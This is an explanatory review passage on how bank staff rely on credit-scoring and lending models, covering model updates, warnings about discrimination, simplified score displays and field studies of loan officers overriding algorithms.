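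To hold the risk at 5% on the old scale, the lender raises the cut-off from 600 to 620. This changes the outcome only for applicants who score 600 to 619, who were approved before and are now rejected. A one-line notice, "approve at 620, not 600", covers every case.

The compatibility score is misleading for this update. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants score between 600 and 619. Their average default risk is now about 7%, so about 93 would repay and 7 would default. Suppose also that the old cut-off gives the right decision, in hindsight, for 810 of the 1,000. The new cut-off rejects all 100, which avoids the 7 defaults but adds 93 errors, because those borrowers would have repaid. The compatibility score is 717/810, or about 89%, and accuracy falls from 81% to 72%.

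Yet the lender gains the profit on 40 loans if it chose 5% because one default wipes out the profit on 19 good loans. The 7 defaults would have cost it the profit on 133 loans, and the 93 good borrowers would have earned it the profit on 93. The score counts both types of error equally and doesn't measure how easily a user can learn where the new errors are.

Retraining could produce 93 new errors scattered across the loan book. A salaried applicant's score may drop from 700 to 590 because of an interaction between her age, postcode and number of credit cards, while her neighbour's score rises. A line in a notice could tell an officer that 93 cases had got worse, but not which decisions to reconsider.

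Many updates fall between these examples. If most of the new errors concern one recognisable group, a notice can name that group, so developers need to look for patterns in the new errors as well as count them.

### Whether it helps to tell users about an update

Hatherley calls the underlying problem "update opacity", which occurs when even experts cannot tell from inspecting a model why its current and previous versions give different outputs for the same case. Existing explanation tools offer little help because they explain one version at a time. An officer cannot use them to find out why an applicant is rejected now when an identical one passed last month.

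A senior credit officer, like an updated model, may change her judgments without telling anyone. Hatherley points to three differences: colleagues can ask a person why she changed her mind, small changes in what she knows seldom transform her judgment, and she affects far fewer decisions than a model does. The first is the most persuasive in a bank, as long as the credit officer gives her real reasons.

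He suggests that developers issue "update cards" after each update, with new performance figures and any changes in the training data and the model's limits and biases. He doubts that the cards would be enough, because nobody could maintain them for a model that changes every other day, they would describe the model in general rather than the case the user is deciding, and they would add to what users have to read. These objections are strong for a retrained model but matter less for the lender's recalibration, where an officer can act on the new cut-off without understanding how the analysts estimated it.

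His article is philosophical and contains no experiment. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) is the most direct test of how to present an update. Its 280 participants watched a program move around a grid, where it gained or lost points for collecting coloured balls and lost points for entering lava. Five times, participants corrected the program's moves and the system then proposed an updated version that fitted the corrections. The researchers warned them that an update could make the program worse.

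One group got only a notice that the program had changed. The others watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. They saw the board they had just given corrections on, a random board, or the board where the two versions' scores differed most.

The choice of example made a large difference when an update was harmful overall. Participants who saw the board with the biggest contrast correctly rejected the update 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the same board as before, which is worse than guessing. A likely reason is that an update can fix the problem a user complained about but cause others elsewhere, and the familiar board shows only the fix.

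Both groups were about equally satisfied with their examples, and participants thought the familiar board showed more clearly how their corrections had changed the program. A lender that asked its officers which notice they preferred could easily pick the less useful one.

The experiment provides less evidence about plain notices, because participants who got one could not reject the update and nobody knows what they would have chosen. Their programs scored lower on average, at 8.11 against 9.77 for the high-contrast group, but some of that gap must come from having no choice.

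A lender could adapt the method by showing loan officers a few past borrowers whom the old and new models scored very differently, along with how their loans turned out. It would have to choose the cases carefully, because an update can be better overall and still do much worse on one case, and an officer who saw only that case would reject a good model. The participants here were not experts, and having trained the program themselves may have made them more inclined to believe it had improved.

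In one experiment in *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023), online workers predicted whether borrowers on the lending platform LendingClub would default. An AI gave its prediction and the two facts that had influenced it most. After 15 loans, the researchers announced an update to the AI, and the workers then judged 15 more.

For some workers, the AI's reasons changed from sensible ones, such as credit score and income, to odd ones, such as the borrower's state and the month the loan began. Wang and Yin chose loans on which all the updated versions made the same predictions, so only the reasons differed between groups. Workers noticed the change, and their reported trust rose or fell depending on whether the new reasons made sense to them. But Wang and Yin found no reliable evidence that the change affected how often workers followed the AI.

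The predictions were no worse, so this does not prove over-reliance. It does suggest that users may not check the output more carefully when their stated trust falls. Because every worker heard about the update, the experiment cannot show what difference the announcement made.

Users may learn little about a model before it changes. In a companion experiment about poisonous mushrooms, the AI's explanations repeated three simple patterns over 15 rounds, but only 98 of 361 participants could then answer three questions about those patterns correctly. Among those 98, the more the explanations seemed to have changed, the more accurate people believed the updated AI to be, although nobody had told them whether any of its predictions were right.

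Solomon and colleagues also cite work by Pareek and colleagues (2024) in which merely notifying users of an update helped to restore trust after an AI had failed. Such a notice is useful if the update fixed the fault, but could encourage over-reliance if the fault remains.

### When the cases change and the model does not

A model can also become unreliable without any update if it starts to receive cases unlike those in its training data. Hatherley describes several causes in medicine, including new record-keeping software and changes in who comes to a hospital. A lender's model might have the same problem, while still producing scores that look normal, if a credit agency began recording missed payments in a new format or the lender opened a branch in a district with many recent immigrants.

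Officers are more likely to notice that an applicant is unlike the people in the developers' data than to notice a change in the risk behind a score. An officer can see, for example, that an applicant has only three months of credit history. If the user guide says that the developers had almost no such people in their data, she knows to rely more on other evidence.

Some experimental evidence supports giving users this kind of information. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) reports that people were better at judging when to trust an AI if they knew either its confidence in each decision or its general strengths and weaknesses. It also cites earlier findings that high accuracy figures can lead to over-reliance, and that people given too much information about a model follow its advice more often, whether or not it is correct. For applicants unlike those in the model's training data, a plain list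 of weaknesses is probably safer than a confidence figure, because the model can give a wrong prediction a high confidence score.

Experience with a model helps some users more than others. Wang and Yin cite research in which people with enough expertise in the subject adjusted their trust as they watched a model perform, while novices expected an AI to correct its own errors over time. Loan officers have the expertise but rarely get to watch a model perform, because the results arrive long after the decision.

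### Applying the findings to language models

Bansal and colleagues used classifiers that give one of two answers, and Solomon and colleagues used a simple game, so their results may not hold for language models. A bank can calculate a compatibility score for a new version of an assistant, as in the earlier example of complaint summaries, but it usually cannot add a penalty for new errors, because the supplier trains the model. If the new version fails on important cases, the bank can delay the switch, restrict what staff use the assistant for, or warn them about the failures.

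The score also requires someone to mark each answer right or wrong, which is difficult with text. Suppose the old version of an assistant sometimes left the date out of a complaint summary, and the new version sometimes leaves out the amount the customer wants back. If both versions fail on the same complaint, a reviewer who marks both summaries wrong would record no new error. But an employee who has learned to check for the date would not notice that the amount is missing, so the bank has to compare the types of error as well as their number.

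## Experiments on over-reliance with bank staff

Telling employees where a model fails is useful only if they then treat its output differently. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether they do in an experiment with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Some participants used a system that considered applicants' gender and nationality, and the researchers told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They followed its advice as often as other participants followed a system that did not consider these characteristics.

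In a smaller experiment with US loan specialists, changing the form of a model's output did improve their decisions. In both experiments the professionals used the model too little overall, unlike the radiologists in the mammogram experiment, who followed wrong suggestions.

### Lending in a game

For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. In the banking half of the study, each applicant received a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 points. The applicant then decided how much to give back, from nothing to all 300. On average, applicants gave back 108 points. In the human-resources half, the same people added up numbers for five minutes.

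The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. The "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score, and the "generic" version also used gender and nationality. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, reports that the fair banking model was 85% accurate and the generic one 92%. The researchers had no separate test set and acknowledge that the models might do worse with new people.

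In the summer of 2023, the professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The researchers randomly assigned them to decide alone, with the fair system, or with the generic one. They paid bankers according to what one of their chosen applicants had given back, which came to €4.40 on average.

Participants who had a system saw an overall grade for each applicant and a grade from −− to ++ for each of the applicant's characteristics. In the generic version, a man might get a plus for his gender and a woman a minus, so participants could see the bias.

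### A warning with no visible effect

Before participants made their choices, the researchers explained how each system worked. They told one group that the generic system included the effect of gender and nationality, so relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They told the other group that relying on the fair system ensured they would not discriminate. Each group also saw a table of its system's preferences, and the table for the generic system showed that it gave gender high importance and favored men. The researchers then checked participants' comprehension by asking whether the system discriminated.

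The researchers predicted that participants would follow the fair system more often, but found no difference. When one applicant's overall grade was two levels above the other's, participants under either system chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Bankers rated the fair system only 0.03 points fairer than the generic one on a four-point scale, a difference that could easily be chance. They also reported relying on their system about 0.3 points less than human-resources staff did. But people's reported reliance did not predict how often they followed the advice, so a bank that surveys its staff about reliance may learn little about their decisions.

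This result suggests that disclosing a limit may not change behaviour, but the experiment is an imperfect test of the warning. No group used the generic system without a warning, so the experiment cannot rule out that participants would have followed it more often if they had not been warned. They also followed both systems so rarely that a warning could not have reduced reliance much.

Some participants may not have seen the use of gender as a fault. Only 17% had said gender was irrelevant to their own choices. When the researchers asked whether choosing by gender in the experiment was acceptable, the bankers' average answer was between "rarely" and "sometimes". A loan officer might respond more strongly to a warning that a score understates the risk of people who have just changed jobs, because that fault would cost the bank money.

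Bankers lost money by disregarding the systems. The table gives the average number of points that applicants returned on a loan of 100.

| Bankers' condition | Bankers | Applicants they chose | Applicants the system preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 225 | 109.1 | – |
| Fair system | 239 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Generic system | 241 | 109.8 | 119.8 |

Bankers who decided alone did no better than chance, and neither system improved their results. Following the advice would have earned them 8 to 10 more points per loan. The true advantage was probably smaller, because the researchers had trained the systems on the same 528 people the bankers were choosing between.

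The figures also show that the incentives conflicted with the warning. The generic system's advice was worth more than the fair system's, and the researchers paid bankers for repayments, not for fairness. A banker who fully understood the warning could still have had a reason to follow the advice.

### Influence from the system and from personal preferences

Although participants followed the systems so little, the advice still affected whom they chose. Without AI, participants from the two professions together slightly favoured women, choosing the woman about 54% of the time when a man and a woman were otherwise alike. They were also about 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an applicant from the other country. Bankers deciding alone did not discriminate by gender or nationality, and gave more weight to income.

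The preference for women disappeared among people who used the fair system. The generic system, which favoured men and Germans, made participants less likely to choose Italians. Its effect on gender bias is less certain. The conference paper reports that it produced a bias against women. The results chapter of the longer report says only that it reduced the bias against men and that the grades for gender had a marginal influence.

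The researchers compared choices while holding the applicants' characteristics constant, because a banker who favors high earners will often agree with a system that grades them highly, even if she never looks at its grades. Better grades still made people more likely to choose an applicant, so the system itself influenced their choices.

Gaudeul and colleagues had also asked participants beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred. These preferences predicted choices about equally well in all three conditions. Suppose one banker would choose the Italian in 56 of 100 mixed pairs and her colleague in 46. If the generic system lowers both numbers by 5, they choose the Italian 51 and 41 times. The gap between them is still 10, because each still acts on her own preferences. The same data can therefore show the influence of both the system and the participants' own preferences.

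In the conference paper, Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people followed the generic system more often when its preferences matched theirs, but the example also raises a doubt about this. The second banker agreed with the system more often than her colleague did, but it changed her choices no more than her colleague's, so higher agreement can come from shared preferences without any extra trust.

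EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary from the team's own institution, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The results on nationality support this, and they raise a difficulty for Article 14 of the AI Act, which relies on overseers to notice and correct such problems. The overseers here failed partly because of their own biases, so making them more sceptical of the system would not have been enough.

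### When to override

Afterwards the researchers interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment for an hour each, and seven also joined group workshops. Participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. One German interviewee who advised customers said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

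An employee with this attitude may not know what to do with a warning that a system "may lead to discrimination". Because the bank bought the system, she could reasonably assume that the bank wants her to follow it. The invented lender's notice was more useful because it included an instruction to check the payslips of people who have recently changed jobs. Adding an instruction might plausibly have made the warning work better, but Gaudeul and colleagues did not test this.

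Participants from finance also wanted to know whether the recommendations they had followed turned out to be right. The experiment gave them no such feedback, and a lender could give it only after a delay and only for the loans it made.

Many interviewees believed they were better than the system at seeing how facts about a person fit together. They thought it judged each characteristic separately and added up the results. Gaudeul and colleagues admit that their display, which was meant to help people understand the system, encouraged some of them to form this false idea of its limits. The models could combine characteristics in complex ways, but the explanation method graded each one separately. The interviews covered only 13 volunteers, so they don't show how common the misunderstanding was among the other participants.

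### A simpler signal for loan specialists

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested whether loan specialists would decide better if they saw less of a model's output. They recruited 149 people in the US with an average of 12 years' experience in lending. Each judged 60 real applications to the lender Home Credit, for which the researchers knew whether the borrower had repaid on time. The first ten were practice. The specialists then judged ten applications in each of five conditions, in random order, and earned 10 cents for every correct decision.

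In one condition they saw only the application. In another they also saw the model's estimate of the chance of repayment, from 0 to 100. In the remaining three they saw only whether this estimate was above a threshold of 30, 50 or 70. Dreyfuss and Hoong call this "coarsening" the signal.

| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The full score | 69.8% |
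| Above or below 30 | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50 | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70 | 66.6% |

When specialists saw only whether the score was above 50, they were right 6 percentage points more often than without help and 4 points more often than with the full score. They also took about 3 seconds (7%) less per application than with the full score. The full score by itself gave no statistically reliable improvement over working without help.

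The estimated gain over the full score was 4 points, with a standard error of 1.7, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 7 points. The estimate fell to 2.9 points when Dreyfuss and Hoong allowed for some applications being harder than others.

The specialists could still have done much better. Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, and following the model on every application 82%. The researchers told them what share of applicants repaid, what data the model had learned from, how to read its score and how well it performed, and they could reopen these details at any time. Many still preferred their own reading of the application when it conflicted with the model. Documentation that users can understand and consult is therefore not enough to make them use a model well. It may have helped somewhat, but the experiment had no group without it for comparison.

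### Why less information can help

A yes-or-no signal contains less information than the full score, so switching to it could only hurt an ideal decision maker. The switch helps people who give too much or too little weight to the information they see.

Suppose a specialist averages her own estimate of an applicant's chance of repaying with the model's, and approves the applicant if the result is at least 50%. If her estimate is 38% and the model's is 58%, the average is 48%, so she rejects him. If the screen shows only that the model's estimate is above 50%, she has to consider what the model usually estimates for such applicants. If that average is 76%, her result is 57%, so she approves him.

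She would have been right to follow the model in the first place. It had all the information in the application, so her reading added nothing to its estimate. The simpler signal groups a mildly favourable case with very favourable ones, which is enough to persuade her to follow the model.

The method can also do harm. If she puts another applicant's chance at 15% and the model's estimate is 95%, the average with the full score is 55 and she approves. With the simpler signal, the average is 45.5 and she rejects a good borrower. The method helps overall if the first kind of case is more common than the second. That is likely when the specialist and the model use the same facts, because extreme disagreements are then rare.

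The same remedy can also correct the opposite mistake, giving the model too much weight. An officer who would approve an applicant with a score of 45 might reject that applicant if told only that the score is below 50. Dreyfuss and Hoong show this mathematically, but most of the specialists' errors came from giving the model too little weight.

The simpler signal therefore mainly corrected under-reliance. It didn't help the specialists spot the model's errors, and by making them follow the model more, it probably led them to accept more of those errors too. Following the model more was still beneficial overall when it was right 82% of the time and the specialists had no information it lacked. But an officer may have information the model lacks, such as a new employment contract. She needs to know whether the model's estimate was 49 or 5 to judge whether the contract should change the decision,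 and the simpler signal shows both as "below 50".

### Choosing the threshold

Dreyfuss and Hoong set their main threshold where someone with only the model's estimate should switch from rejecting to approving. If a repaid loan earns a profit G and a default causes a loss L, a lender should approve when the chance of repayment p satisfies

p × G ≥ (1 − p) × L, or p ≥ L / (L + G)

In the experiment, a correct approval and a correct rejection each earned 10 cents, so the threshold for approving a loan was a 50% chance of repayment. At the invented lender, one default cancels the profit on 19 good loans, so the threshold is 95% (19/20). This is equivalent to the 5% default risk behind the lender's cut-off.

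Moving the threshold changes which applicants get a favourable message and how much the message impresses the officer. "Above 30" is only weakly favourable, because most applicants score above 30. The specialists noticed this and approved a larger share of applicants when the threshold they had passed was higher. Dreyfuss and Hoong show that their rule gives a threshold close to the best possible one if a small shift in the threshold hardly changes which messages officers follow, and if the applications where officers follow the message are similar to the rest.

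The poor results at 30 and 70 matter for banks that already simplify their scores, because simplifying a score is no improvement if the boundaries are in the wrong place. The German lenders described earlier used traffic-light colours. In the US, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, run systems that sort applications into categories such as "Approve/Eligible" and "Refer".

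A two-way signal would also save a loan officer from having to learn a new cut-off after a recalibration. When default odds double, the invented lender's analysts could move the boundary from 600 to 620 without her seeing the change, and she would go on approving everyone marked "yes". But if the analysts forgot to move it, she would see the same "yes" for an applicant whose risk had nearly doubled and, without seeing a number, would have little reason to suspect a problem. Dreyfuss and Hoong suggest that lenders can reset the boundary as models change, but they used the same model throughout and did not test this.

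### Who benefited and what they preferred

Men gained almost four times as much from the model's help as women, although both did about equally well without it. Specialists gained more if they had less experience or thought they knew little that the model didn't. Dreyfuss and Hoong predict that setting a threshold for each specialist based on their past decisions would add another 2.5 points to accuracy. A bank that tried this would have to explain why two specialists saw different messages about the same applicant.

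At the end of the experiment, 69 specialists chose to work with the full score, 45 with a yes-or-no signal and 35 without the model. Many said their ideal threshold would be above 50, although the threshold of 70 had produced the lowest accuracy. As in the grid game with competing program updates, users' preferences poorly predicted which display would help them most.

Dreyfuss and Hoong cite a study by Agarwal and colleagues (2025) in which online workers checking facts with AI help did no better with a coarser signal than with the full one. Simplifying the signal therefore helped lending professionals in one experiment but not online workers in another. The results may differ because of the participants, the task or the way each team simplified the score, so a bank should try the method on its own staff before adopting it.

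### Deciding first, explanations and training

Another remedy is to ask users for their own judgment before they see the model's. This is a form of "cognitive forcing", which means designing a system so that users have to think about a case before they can accept its output. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and list cognitive forcing and getting a second opinion among the measures that improved reliance.

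Dreyfuss and Hoong's data, which come from people who work in lending, are less encouraging about this method. In about 90% of cases, the researchers asked specialists to estimate the chance of repayment before showing them the second piece of information, which was usually the model's signal. In the other cases, they asked only at the end. The timing made no systematic difference to the decisions, nor did it matter whether the specialist saw the application or the model's signal first. But an estimate commits a person less than a decision does, and there were few comparison cases, so the researchers could have missed a modest benefit.

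Even if deciding before seeing the model's answer doesn't improve an officer's decisions, it gives the bank the record it needs to measure her reliance. Suppose she judges 200 applications and the model disagrees with her on 40. The model is right on 30 of these, and she switches to its answer on 12 of the 30. She is right on the other 10 and keeps her answer on 8. She has therefore rejected good advice 18 times and accepted bad advice twice. Researchers call the two success rates, 12/30 and 8/10, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Her manager could see from these rates that she needs to trust the model more, whereas a general warning about automation bias would push her to trust it less.

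Explanations have a weaker record. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, showing users similar examples, the facts that influenced a prediction, or how uncertain the AI was had no clear effect on appropriate reliance. Some studies found that explanations increased over-reliance. One possible reason is that an explanation can make wrong advice sound convincing, and checking it takes effort. People seem to make that effort when the answer matters to them. Raees and Papangelis cite work in which people were less likely to over-rely when a mistake could embarrass them in front of their boss than when they were judging the mood of a tweet.

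Training is a difficult alternative. Dreyfuss and Hoong review earlier research and find that teaching people to avoid biases mostly fails unless the training is extensive, and that any benefit tends to stay within the subject taught. An hour's course on automation bias is therefore unlikely to carry over to a bank's new model.

### Why some people follow too much and others too little

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Part of the contrast with the radiologists comes from what was measured. The radiologists' accuracy fell sharply on cases where the suggestion was wrong, whereas Gaudeul and colleagues measured how often people followed advice in general. Someone who accepts 55% of recommendations without being able to tell good ones from bad accepts 55% of the wrong ones and rejects 45% of the right ones. That person both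 over-relies and under-relies on the model, and urging them to trust it more or less would reduce one error only by increasing the other.

The users also differ. Raees and Papangelis report that people who lack expertise rely more on AI, especially as a task gets harder. Professionals often have their own methods and believe they can see things the model misses. In the loan experiment, those who believed this most strongly responded least to the model. They were wrong in that experiment, but bank staff sometimes do see things a model misses.

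A model's track record probably also affects how much people rely on it. The radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, which gave them a reason to trust the eleventh. The bankers in the Commission's experiment never found out whether any recommendation was right. A loan officer who has worked with a reliable score for years is more like the radiologists in this respect, and she may be more likely to over-rely on the model after it changes than either lending experiment suggests.

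### Stakes and accountability

The loan specialists saw the displays in random order, so the simpler display very probably caused their better decisions. The effect could be larger or smaller in their daily work.

The Commission's game resembled lending less than Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment did. Its applicants had no duty to repay and faced no consequences if they kept the money, so a banker's experience with incomes and debts was of little use. Participants also had to choose one of two people, whereas a loan officer can approve both or neither. Dreyfuss and Hoong used real applications, but the specialists spent less than a minute on each and risked 10 cents. The experiment included only applicants who had received loans, because outcomes are known only for them, so the applications that were hardest to decide may have been missing.

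Neither experiment involved a language-model assistant. Both showed users grades, numbers or short fixed messages, which they can compare from one case to the next. An assistant that writes a credit memo may give a sound recommendation with a faulty reason, or a faulty recommendation with a sound reason, and the bank has no single threshold it could adjust to help its staff.

Accountability is the hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment, and it could make staff rely on a model either more or less. An officer who has to answer for defaults may check a recommendation more carefully. But one of the Commission's interviewees said that staff could follow the system's suggestion, or depart from it if they had a good justification. Under such a rule, accepting the recommendation takes no extra work, so a busy officer has a reason to accept it even when she has doubts. Participants in the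 experiments could disagree with the model without explaining why, which may partly explain why they disagreed so often. The next section describes a lending field experiment that examines disagreement between staff and a model at work. A bank could also study the effect of its own rule by requiring written reasons only for overrides at some branches, and for a random sample of all decisions at others.

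## Field studies of lending, financial advice and accounting

The loan specialists who tested simplified scores risked 10 cents each time they overruled the model. At an actual lender, overruling the model puts real money at risk and stays on the officer's record. Several research teams have studied people who make decisions under these conditions.

### A few well-aimed overrides

*The Power of Disagreement*, by Tian Lu and two colleagues, reports a field experiment in which loan evaluators judged each application on their own, then saw an algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The researchers compared four conditions, varying whether evaluators had limited or rich information about the borrower and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons.

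The evaluators' final decisions were better than both their first decisions and the algorithm's recommendations, counting correct approvals and correct denials. Lu told ASU News in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already highly accurate, so following it was usually sensible. The improvement came from the fairly few cases in which the algorithm was wrong and an evaluator corrected it.

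Evaluators who saw the algorithm's reasons did not disagree with it substantially more often, but their overrides were more selective and more effective. In a hypothetical example, an algorithm is right on 900 of 1,000 applications, and evaluators override it 40 times whether or not they see its reasons. Without the reasons, 18 overrides correct a mistake and 22 reverse a correct recommendation, which leaves 896 correct decisions. With the reasons, 28 correct a mistake and 12 reverse a correct recommendation, which brings the total to 916. Evaluators can therefore go from making the algorithm's decisions worse to improving them while their override rate stays at 4%.

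Disagreeing with the algorithm too often did harm. If the same evaluators overrode 200 recommendations and caught 50 of the algorithm's 100 mistakes, they would also overturn 150 correct recommendations, and only 800 decisions would be right.

Evaluators were more likely to disagree with the algorithm, and their disagreement was more likely to improve the decision, when the factors it highlighted seemed inconsistent. Lu and his colleagues call this "self-contradiction". For example, an algorithm might recommend rejecting an applicant but list a steady salary and a clean repayment record among its main reasons. Ordinary differences between how evaluators and the algorithm made decisions also led to disagreement, but not to better results. An officer who always gives more weight to job history than the model does will keep disagreeing about the same kind of applicant, without necessarily being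 right.

In *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, a summary of his research, Lu reports that showing evaluators the machine's reasons made the collaboration more valuable when they had rich information about the borrower and less valuable when they had little, perhaps because evaluators with few facts had nothing to check the reasons against. Lu and Yingjie Zhang found something similar in another microloan experiment. Evaluators did not improve on the machine with either a large amount of information or explanations alone, but with both, they reduced the default rate. A bank that adds explanations to a screen showing little else could therefore make its officers' decisions worse.

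The experiment varied information and reasons and did not test encouragement, although ASU News introduces the research as showing that officers decide better when encouraged to evaluate recommendations critically. Lu and other colleagues tested encouragement in a separate microlending experiment that is still under review. When they presented evaluators as the main authority in the decision, the evaluators processed information more deeply and felt more responsible. Lu reports that this did not make their decisions worse, which does not show that it made them better.

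Lu also describes the results as fairer, because the evaluators rejected fewer qualified borrowers without significantly increasing risky approvals. But this doesn't show that men and women, or people of different nationalities, had equal chances.

As in the experiment with loan specialists, researchers can usually count correct denials only among applicants whom a lender once approved.

### What officers know that the model does not

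An officer can also improve on a model by knowing something missing from its data. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) studied this with 428 companies that lend to customers by letting them pay for goods later. The companies used a platform called Credit2B, whose neural network predicted whether each customer would pay on time. The platform turned this prediction into a credit score and a recommended credit line.

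The researchers randomly gave half the suppliers a slider. It started at the recommended credit line, and suppliers could move it up or down to reflect their expertise and private information. The other half saw only the score and the recommendation. Together, the two groups had close to 500,000 customers.

Suppliers with the slider departed further from the recommendations than before, and this increase was 18% larger than in the other group. They moved credit from some customers to others without lending more in total, and their customers' payments and later credit scores improved more than in the other group.

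The improvement in credit risk came entirely from customers that were private firms with neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. For all other customers, the two groups of suppliers did about equally well. This fits the idea that human judgment helps most where the model has the least information.

When several suppliers were competing for a customer, those with the slider did worse on credit risk but saw a larger increase in future orders. They may have knowingly accepted some late payment to win business. If so, judging their overrides only by late payments would wrongly count these decisions as mistakes. The same problem arises at a bank if an officer approves a doubtful loan to keep a valuable customer.

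Costello and colleagues caution that the experiment was short, that trade credit differs from other lending and that they could not observe the suppliers' incentives. Suppliers without the slider could still ignore a recommended credit line, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. Costello served on the platform's advisory board, which is a reason to want an independent replication.

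Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied loan officers at a company in China's Zhejiang province that lends to small businesses. The company relied on experts until 2020 and then on AI alone. In mid-2023 it brought loan officers back, partly because a new 24% cap on interest rates limited how much more the AI could charge risky borrowers.

The AI now analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A randomly assigned officer then meets the applicant online for about 30 minutes, makes the final decision and records the reasons. The researchers analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024.

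| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit line | CNY 126,947 | CNY 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | CNY 12,109 (hypothetical) | CNY 13,153 |

By this calculation, officers added about 9% to profit. But nobody lent on the AI's terms, so the researchers had to estimate what those loans would have earned. Suppose the AI recommended a credit line of 100,000 yuan, the officer approved 150,000 and the borrower drew 120,000. The researchers assume that on the AI's terms he would have drawn the same share of his credit line, or 80,000. If he defaulted after repaying half of the actual loan, they assume he would have done the same with the smaller one. Where the AI had recommended rejection, they assume the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate.

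The assumption about defaults is the weakest. Liu (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, a set of comments on the study, points out that the officer's larger loan may be the reason the borrower defaulted. The calculation then counts the default against the AI, even though the AI's own terms might have prevented it. The method therefore misses the damage from officers' judgment in the cases where that damage is greatest.

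Chen and colleagues partly answer this objection. They got similar results for loans that were unlikely to default, and very few borrowers in the sample ultimately failed to repay the principal. But with so few failures, the study provides little evidence on whether officers can spot a bad borrower. The officers approved 27% more credit than the AI recommended and earned 9% more profit, so much of their contribution may have come from lending more.

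The average gain from the officers' changes was also small compared with its variation across loans. It averaged 0.2% of the loan amount, with a standard deviation of about 6%, and the changes reduced profit on about 43% of loans. If the AI's terms had earned 0.2% of the loan amount more than the researchers assumed, the officers' average advantage would have disappeared.

The study is more useful for understanding when officers help. They added more value when their notes recorded what they had learned in conversation, such as a family's willingness to support the business or an explanation for a lawsuit. They added less when they came from the same town as the borrower or had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. They also did worse at peak hours and around national holidays. These are all correlations, but applications were assigned randomly, which makes it less likely that some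 officers got easier cases.

On 1 July 2024 the company began explicitly considering the quality of approved loans when evaluating officers. Afterwards, officers' personal knowledge added more value and their conflicts of interest did less harm, but their tiredness and resistance to the AI's advice did more harm. Greater accountability may therefore lead officers to make better use of their own knowledge without making them better at accepting good advice. The policy applied to all officers at once, so other changes that summer could have contributed to these results.

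### Lending without an underwriter

Removing the human decision altogether can improve a lender's results. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studied a large US car lender that randomly sent loan applications either to an automated system or to human underwriters. The automated system's loans were 10.2% more profitable, and their default rate was 6.8% lower.

Both percentages are relative differences. In slides from 2021, Jansen and colleagues put the profit on human-underwritten loans at 26.4% and the machine's advantage at 2.7 percentage points. Machine-underwritten loans had a default rate 1.6 percentage points lower. Their interest rates were also about 0.44 percentage points higher, which would account for some of the extra profit.

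The experiment covered about 2 million applications from more than 4,000 car dealerships, so chance differences between the two groups of applicants are very unlikely to explain the result. Only about 140,000 applications, or 7%, became loans, and the profit figures are averages for those loans. Because the machine may have lent to different people, the experiment is a fair test of the two ways of lending but doesn't show that the machine would have earned more from the same borrowers.

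Human underwriters did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complex ones. Some of the gap seems to come from their incentives. The lender placed restrictions on risky borrowers who wanted more than 125% of the car's value, or $25,000 for a $20,000 car. Lenders compete for these loans, and an underwriter could offer a more attractive price just below that threshold. Human underwriters made more risky loans there, at lower interest rates. After three years, the default rate on loans just below the threshold was 8 percentage points lower for the machine.

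The car experiment made a different comparison from the studies in which people improved on an algorithm, so its result does not necessarily contradict theirs. The car lender's underwriters made their decisions without seeing the machine's recommendations, whereas Lu's evaluators and the officers in Zhejiang saw the algorithm's advice before making their final decision. The experiment therefore could not test whether underwriters over-rely on recommendations. It shows how much unaided judgment can cost a lender, but not whether the same underwriters would have improved on the machine's recommendations or made them worse.

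### The loans nobody made

A lender that wants to measure over-reliance among its own officers soon finds that half the evidence is missing.

| | Officer approves | Officer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Model recommends approval | The lender learns whether the borrower repays | Nobody finds out |
| Model recommends rejection | The lender learns whether the borrower repays | Nobody finds out |

A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it approves the loan. It can therefore detect over-reliance when an officer follows a model's bad recommendation to approve and the borrower defaults, but not when she follows a bad recommendation to reject and the applicant goes elsewhere. The same limit applies to under-reliance. The lender can see what happened when she approved someone the model would have rejected, but not what would have happened if she had accepted the model's recommendation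 to approve someone she rejected.

A lender's records show how often a loan officer overrides the model, but not how many of the applicants she rejected would have defaulted. If she rejects 100 applicants whom the model recommended, the records are the same whether 20 of them would have defaulted, in which case she saved the lender a great deal of money, or only 3, in which case she turned away 97 good customers.

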